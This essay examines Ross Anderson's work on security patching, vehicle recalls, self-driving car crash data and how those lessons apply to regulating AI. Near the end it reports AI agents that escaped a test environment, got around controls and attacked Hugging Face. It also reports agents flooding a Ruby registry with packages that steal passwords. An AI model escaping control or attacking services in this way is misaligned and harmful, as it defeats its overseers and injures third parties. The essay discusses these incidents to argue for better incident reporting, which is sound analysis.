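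Anderson's estimates were too low for fuel and high for production. His 35 tonnes for fuel over 300,000 km is 117 grams per kilometre, little more than half of what the average medium petrol car emits in use. Production estimates vary a lot. Auto Express gives 6 tonnes for a Volkswagen up!, about 17 for a BMW 3 Series and up to 35 for a Land Rover Discovery, so his production figure suits a large SUV better than a saloon.

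The textbook went further and warned that, if cars lasted only six years, switching from petrol to electric would not save any carbon dioxide. On Negri and Bieker's figures it would save a lot, since three short-lived electric cars emit 37 tonnes and one long-lived petrol car emits 69. The warning is more plausible for heavy cars. Auto Express reported Polestar's calculation that building each of its first Polestar 2 electric cars emitted 26.1 tonnes, so building three would emit 78 tonnes. But this compares a large electric car with a petrol car the size of a Volkswagen Golf, and Polestar's figure excludes anything after the car leaves the factory, whereas Negri and Bieker allow for recycling.

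People still disagree about how much electric cars reduce emissions. DW's *Are electric cars really bad for the environment?* (2026) describes a report from the Technical University of Munich that puts the average reduction at 41%, compared with Negri and Bieker's 73%. Even if the lower figure is right, production would not account for half of a petrol car's emissions.

The calculation also assumes that the unpatched car is scrapped. If the owner exports it instead, nobody has to build another car for the buyer abroad, but the old one remains a security risk there. Anderson said that all the cars in Nairobi were between 10 and 20 years old, and asked who would write patches for them.

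### Patches as cheap recalls

A company that can deliver security patches can use the same system to repair safety faults. Leverett and colleagues compared a recall costing several billion dollars with a patch costing several million to investigate, write, test and send out. Many recalls cost less than billions, as the Jeep recall of 2015 almost certainly did, but a remote update is still much cheaper than a garage visit for every car.

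They concluded that regulators should then demand repairs for smaller hazards. If a fault will probably cause $50 million of harm, a regulator could reasonably hesitate to order a $2 billion recall, but would have no good reason to hesitate if the repair cost $5 million. Without pressure from the regulator, the carmaker could keep the savings.

In February 2024 Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States to enlarge the lettering on some warning lights, which it did with an over-the-air update. This seems to be the sort of small hazard that Leverett and colleagues had in mind, but Tesla recalled the cars because the lettering broke a federal standard. The law requires a recall for such a breach unless the regulator agrees that it has no real effect on safety. Because updates are cheap, Tesla probably had little reason to ask for an exemption.

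In July 2024 Tesla recalled another 1.85 million cars because they might not detect an unlatched bonnet, which could fly open and block the driver's view. Tesla's software update could not repair a faulty latch switch, but it could detect the open bonnet and warn the driver.

The recall of December 2023 was less reassuring. It covered about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States, and added warnings and checks to the Autopilot driver-assistance system. Four months later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating whether the update had worked, after reports of 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A cheap patch can reach every car within weeks without removing the hazard, so regulators who order more patches will also need to check more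 often whether they worked.

Updates can also create hazards. In October 2025 an over-the-air update caused some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids to lose power while people were driving them. An ordinary recall usually reaches cars a few at a time, which gives the maker a chance to notice a bad repair. Makers can get some of the same protection by sending an update to a small group of cars first, but they have less time to do this when a security patch is urgent.

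### Who has to supply updates, and for how long

In October 2016 an attacker used Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, to knock Twitter offline in the eastern United States for several hours. It included about 200,000 security cameras, many of them in Brazil and Vietnam. Anderson heard the news on the train home from presenting the study in Brussels. The cameras had default passwords, and nobody could patch their software. (He blamed Xiaomi in the textbook, but the company usually held responsible was Hangzhou Xiongmai, another Chinese manufacturer.)

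Anderson and his co-authors recommended that makers certify, as part of the CE mark, that they could patch their products. That proposal failed, as did an attempt to require secure default settings through the EU's rules on radio equipment, which Mozilla lobbied against. The third attempt, the Sale of Goods Directive (2019/771), passed in 2019. It entitles consumers who buy goods containing software to the updates they can reasonably expect, and has applied since January 2022.

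Anderson hoped this would mean at least ten years for cars and fridges, because makers already had to supply spare parts for that long. In *Future challenges in security engineering* (Anderson, 2022), he suggested about 20 years for cars, allowing three for development, seven on sale and ten after the last one left the showroom. He suggested 15 years for domestic appliances, 15 or 20 for pacemakers and perhaps 40 for substations.

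The directive supports such periods only weakly. It makes the seller responsible for patches, but the seller usually can't write them and has to get them from the maker. It protects consumers, so a hospital or an electricity company can't rely on it. A buyer who disagrees with the seller about what is reasonable may have to go to court.

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) comes much closer to what Anderson wanted. It makes security part of the CE mark and requires manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and to be able to repair vulnerabilities through updates. The support period must reflect how long people will probably use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy. The act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting,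 and 11 December 2027 for most other obligations.

A camera like those in the Mirai network could not then legally go on sale in the EU. But most of the damage came from cameras outside the EU, so the act will help against another Mirai only if manufacturers use the same design worldwide. The five-year minimum is also far below Anderson's 15 years for an appliance. A manufacturer that chose five years for a fridge would have trouble justifying it, since people keep fridges longer, but the choice would stand unless the authorities challenged it.

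The act excludes cars and medical devices because they have their own rules. The medical device regulation requires a device to remain safe for the lifetime its maker indicates, but does not set a number of years for patches. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing cyberattacks, and applies in the EU on the same timetable as the rules on updates. The system must cover a model until the last car is off the road, and the maker must deal with serious threats within a "reasonable timeframe".

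On paper this is longer than the 20 years Anderson suggested, but the regulation certifies the maker's processes and does not guarantee a patch for any particular car in any particular year. It also applies only to new vehicles, so it does not cover the millions already on the road. It has still affected what companies sell. Porsche withdrew its petrol Macan from the EU market in 2024 because its older electronics did not meet the new requirements.

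It is hard to say how long carmakers now promise to supply security updates, because their published offers often cover maps or remote-control apps rather than security patches, and the UN regulations do not make them give buyers an end date. Anderson reported in 2018 that carmakers thought their responsibility ended five years after they sold the last car of a model, and in 2020 that they were resisting anything beyond six years. Phone makers, which Anderson used as his bad example, have become more specific. Google promised three years of patches for its Nexus phones, and since 2023 it has promised seven for new Pixel phones.

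An automotive security engineer in the 2019 audience told Anderson that he was describing the industry of the 1980s. The engineer said that engineers were already considering vehicle lives of 30 or 40 years, that updates were about to become mandatory, and that nobody talked about six years. Anderson answered that he had heard senior executives discuss six years for self-driving cars at closed industry meetings, and that "we've disabused them" of the idea. The engineer was right about the rules, which the UN body adopted six months later. Outsiders cannot check what the executives said, but both accounts could be true, because engineers can design a car for 30 years while their managers budget for six. If carmakers had to print an end date for patches on the sales contract, as fridge makers soon will, buyers could see which period the company had chosen.

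## Self-driving cars and lessons for regulating AI

Buyers who knew when patches for a self-driving car would end still wouldn't know whether the car remained safe after each patch. Regulators would find it hard to judge the safety of even the software the car is first sold with.

### Why driving is harder to test than braking

Anderson explained the difficulty in *Assurance and Sustainability* by comparing braking systems. Anti-lock brakes are fairly easy to test, because engineers understand the physics of skidding and have a long accident history. Emergency brake assist is harder to test, because it has to infer what the driver wants. If the driver's foot moves from the accelerator to the brake in under 300 milliseconds and presses with at least 2 kg of force, the car brakes as hard as it can. Anderson once triggered his by accident. Automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop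 the car when a child or a dog runs out, has to interpret the whole street ahead. It does this partly with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer.

A self-driving car also has to infer what other people intend. *Taking Stock*, another version of the textbook chapter *New Directions?*, gives the example of a car ahead signalling a turn and slowing down. A human driver keeps going, expecting the car to be gone in time, while an automatic system may brake hard. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, drivers settle who goes first with a wave or a glance. Software that can't do this has to wait for bigger gaps, which annoys the drivers behind.

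Nobody can list all such situations in advance. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method as "find-and-fix", in which companies collect as much driving data as they can and improve the software when a new kind of crash turns up. A car that passed the test is therefore soon running different software from the version that was tested.

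Engineers who change a written rule can see what they changed, but retraining a neural network alters a huge number of internal values at once. A network that learns to recognise people pushing bicycles may get worse at something else. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search engine until 2016, avoided machine learning for years because he found it too hard to tell which input had produced a given result. The UN rules on updates let a carmaker retest only what a patch affects, but retraining could affect almost anything the car does.

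### The Uber crash

Anderson wanted a "learning system", in which investigators get the data from each crash and makers use the findings to repair every car. His main example was the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

The investigation found that the software kept changing its classification of her and never settled on "pedestrian", because she was not on a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior", meaning too many false alarms. The company relied instead on a safety driver, who was watching television. Even an attentive driver might have reacted too late, since an airline crew takes about eight seconds to regain proper control after an autopilot fails.

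Each of these findings suggests a fix, and Anderson thought it should be possible to send out an update that stops the same thing happening again. Aviation already works this way, with accident reports going to pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft designers. The nearest equivalent on the roads is a highways department redesigning a junction after several accidents. The department usually knows only where each accident happened, how serious it was and the sentence or two a police officer wrote about it. Cars record many megabytes of data about a crash, but in 2020 carmakers generally released this data only under a court order.

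Uber could fix its own cars without a new law. But other companies' cars may have had the same flaw, and their engineers could check for it only if they learned in detail what had gone wrong.

### The Autosteer figures

Regulators need the data too, as a dispute over Tesla's lane-keeping feature Autosteer showed. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after Autosteer was installed. It did not publish the number of crashes or the mileage. A small statistics firm requested both under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency refused because disclosure might cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The firm sued, a judge issued an opinion against the agency, and the agency released the data 641 days after the request.

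Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the original analysis, found that the agency had used data from all 43,781 cars. Deployments rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, only in the 13% of cars for which Tesla had supplied complete mileage. The textbook wrongly says that the agency had considered only 13% of the data and that the full data showed the rise, which it gives as 57%.

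Most of the other cars had gaps in their records. For 8,881 of them, Tesla gave one odometer reading from before the installation and another from some time after it. The agency ignored the roughly 59 million miles these cars drove between the two readings. For another 14,260 cars, the agency counted 15 airbag deployments before the installation but no miles. Both choices made the crash rate before installation look too high, which made Autosteer look better.

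The rates below follow from the counts that Quality Control Systems published. The last two rows show how much the rates depend on where the missing 59 million miles belong.

| Cars | Airbag deployments per million miles before Autosteer | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781, as the agency counted | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| 5,714 with complete mileage | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |
| 8,881 with a gap, all missing miles counted as before | 0.44 | 0.71 | +61% |
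| The same 8,881, all missing miles counted as after | 1.59 | 0.37 | −77% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the rise in the crash rate among cars with complete records. The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, put the margins of error at 0.13 for the earlier rate and 0.15 for the later one. But those cars were not a random sample, and Quality Control Systems Corp. warned that the data on them might be unreliable, because cars with more miles seemed to have fewer crashes. The agency also never asked for figures on the same models without Autopilot, an obvious comparison group.

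The data therefore can't show whether Autosteer made Teslas safer or more dangerous. But they support Anderson's demand for access, because no outsider could have discovered the missing miles from a published percentage. They also support his point about regulators without engineers. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Insurance Journal, in *Study Questions Safety Claims About Tesla Autopilot’s Steering Feature* (2019), that an "overworked, overwhelmed" agency had done a back-of-the-envelope calculation and that people had made too much of it.

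### Robotaxis since 2020

In 2020 Anderson doubted that a self-driving car could drive everywhere a person can unless somebody invented artificial general intelligence. He asked how such a car would deal with eight students carrying a bed, or an Indian temple procession. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was then running a taxi service in 50 square miles of Phoenix, but not in rain or dust storms.

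Waymo has since gone much further. In February 2026 it reported about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its cars still work only within chosen areas, which the Society of Automotive Engineers calls level 4 automation. Anderson's doubt about level 5, which would mean driving anywhere, still stands, but he was too pessimistic about crowded city streets. He had better reason to doubt remote supervision. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, partly because they sent requests for help faster than staff could answer them.

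Waymo's researchers estimated in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same cities, based on 56.7 million miles driven without a safety driver. That distance is too short to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would probably have had fewer than one fatal crash over the same distance.

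Outsiders can check part of this because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, which is also missing from the Autosteer data, although Waymo does so voluntarily. They can also ask the agency to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential. One expert quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) wanted independent researchers to examine robotaxi data, and regulation if companies refused to share it.

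A reporting rule also depends on companies being honest. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company recalled its cars and stopped operating.

A cooperative company can fix a whole fleet quickly. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle and the software mispredicted its path. Waymo had updated its whole fleet about a month later. But in late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent this.

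Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to what Anderson wanted. A self-driving car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and a company has to take legal responsibility for how it drives. The government must monitor how such cars perform in use. Companies commit a crime if they withhold or falsify important safety information, which addresses the worry about dishonest manufacturers that Volkswagen's emissions cheating had raised. The act also provides for inspectors who, like aviation investigators, look for the causes of incidents rather than assign blame. The government planned pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the act works.

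### Getting machine learning patched

Anderson's views on machine learning grew partly out of work on car cameras. Researchers had shown that small stickers could make a vision system read a 30 mph sign as 60. In his 2022 talk, Anderson doubted that anyone would bother to crash cars with deceptive images from a projector, but he thought the car as a whole should be able to cope. At least one carmaker had made its vision system harder to fool by making it less sensitive, and relied more on radar and ultrasonic sensors. His own group instead trained networks so that an attack would produce unusual internal values, which could trigger an alarm and put the car into a slow, cautious mode.

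In both cases the protection came from the system around the network. *Taking Stock* recommends the same approach for machine learning generally: filter what goes into the model, hire people to attack it, and have procedures for receiving reports of flaws and sending out updates. The chapter also says the "first port of call should be existing law and policy". Anderson was writing about the ethics of using personal data, where he thought companies were ignoring what doctors and teachers had learned from paper records. His claim is narrower than saying that existing law is enough for AI.

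He also had some evidence on whether makers of machine-learning systems fix flaws. His student Nicholas Boucher led work on text that looks normal to people but that software reads differently. One version affected language-processing services, such as machine translation and filters for abusive posts. The other, called Trojan Source, affected most programming languages and could hide malicious code from human reviewers.

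The researchers reported Trojan Source privately to suppliers before publishing it. Krebs on Security (2021) quoted them as saying that 19 software suppliers had acknowledged the report and nine of those had committed to a patch. According to Anderson, most of the affected languages and code editors had a fix by September 2022, although Oracle had refused to make one for Java. Of the large language-processing services, only Google had done anything.

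This might be because repairing a flaw in a language model can require "prohibitively expensive retraining", as *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) notes. But Anderson said these companies could simply have cleaned up the text before it reached the model. At one of them, the machine-learning and security teams blamed each other. Anderson ended the talk by asking how to motivate machine-learning teams to patch.

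In *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson called the episode a natural experiment. They also compared companies with non-profits, and companies that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced them. The language services may have been slower because they had less to fear, which weakens the episode as a comparison between code and machine learning. Malicious code that slips past a reviewer can compromise everyone who runs the program, whereas a bad translation usually does less harm.

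More recent evidence is mixed. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that could reveal the subject of encrypted conversations. In June 2025, 28 language-model providers were told about it. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had fixed it by October, while others declined or never answered. Some large AI companies now patch within months, at least when they can fix the service without changing the model.

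### From cars to general-purpose AI

Anderson died two months before the EU adopted its AI Act. His 2023 Light Blue Touchpaper post *Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?* was about language models, but only the effects of training them on text from other models. The lessons for AI regulation in the rest of this section are inferences from his argument about cars and medical devices, and he might not have endorsed all of them.

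If safety depends on what happens after a product is on sale, regulators should keep checking AI systems after release. The AI Act takes this approach to systems it calls high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must monitor them in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. If the software keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and described in the original assessment don't require a new one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Cars are largely outside the act and remain under the vehicle rules.

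The Commission itself regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Incident reporting is weaker than these powers suggest. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents, or copies working on their own, had got around the controls, and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI told the Commission, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that a literal reading of the act might not have required this. The act counts an incident as serious only if it results in death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property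 or the environment, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords.

If one accepts Anderson's distinction between accidents and attacks, it makes little sense to wait for an injury before requiring a report. The FDA warned hospitals about the Symbiq pump before anyone had died, and a rule that requires harm, as the AI Act's definition does, would not have covered that flaw. California's law has the same problem, since three of its four categories of reportable incident require physical harm. LawAI recommends that California also require reports of near misses, and suggests that Europe protect companies from penalties when they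 report incidents, as aviation does.

Companies will want to keep such reports secret. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early-warning system for dangerous AI abilities, would exempt trade secrets in these reports from freedom-of-information requests. Some protection is reasonable, because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers. But the agency in the Autosteer case withheld its data on similar grounds, and its mistake went uncorrected for two years. Giving independent experts confidential access would be safer than relying on the regulator alone.

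Those experts would be scarce, which is the argument for sharing them among regulators. Britain left AI to its existing regulators and in 2023 set up a central institute to test advanced models. This resembles the arrangement Leverett and colleagues had recommended for connected products, except that the institute has no power to compel companies. A private member's bill that year would have created an AI Authority to help regulators work consistently and to look for gaps in what they covered, but it did not become law before the 2024 election. The EU has gone further by making one office responsible for the models and leaving many of their uses to national authorities.

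Anderson's preference for industry-specific rules suits AI less well than cars. A brake controller has one purpose, while the same language model can draft a prescription, write a car's software and answer a bank's customers. The Institute for the Future of Work makes a related criticism of the AI Act, that it relies on a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse although AI can behave in ways its makers did not foresee. Medical and transport regulators can still judge how people use a model in their own industries, but they are not well placed to fix a flaw in the model itself, which would appear in all those industries at once. Regulators therefore have to rely more on general rules for AI than for cars.

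The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify under Anderson's argument, which distinguishes accidents from attacks by people. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in, but it wasn't a random failure, because the agents searched for weaknesses as a human attacker would. A regulator with separate safety and security departments would have trouble deciding which should investigate. That difficulty is a better argument for combining the departments than any Anderson had in 2016.

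Recalling an AI model can be harder than recalling a car. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, faster than any carmaker. But many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model, but it can't delete the copies. People can keep copying the weights indefinitely, while unpatched cars in Nairobi eventually wear out. Anderson wanted regulators to shift their effort from testing before sale to repair afterwards. For models with downloadable weights, they would instead have to shift effort towards testing before release, because that is the developer's last reliable chance to fix a dangerous flaw.
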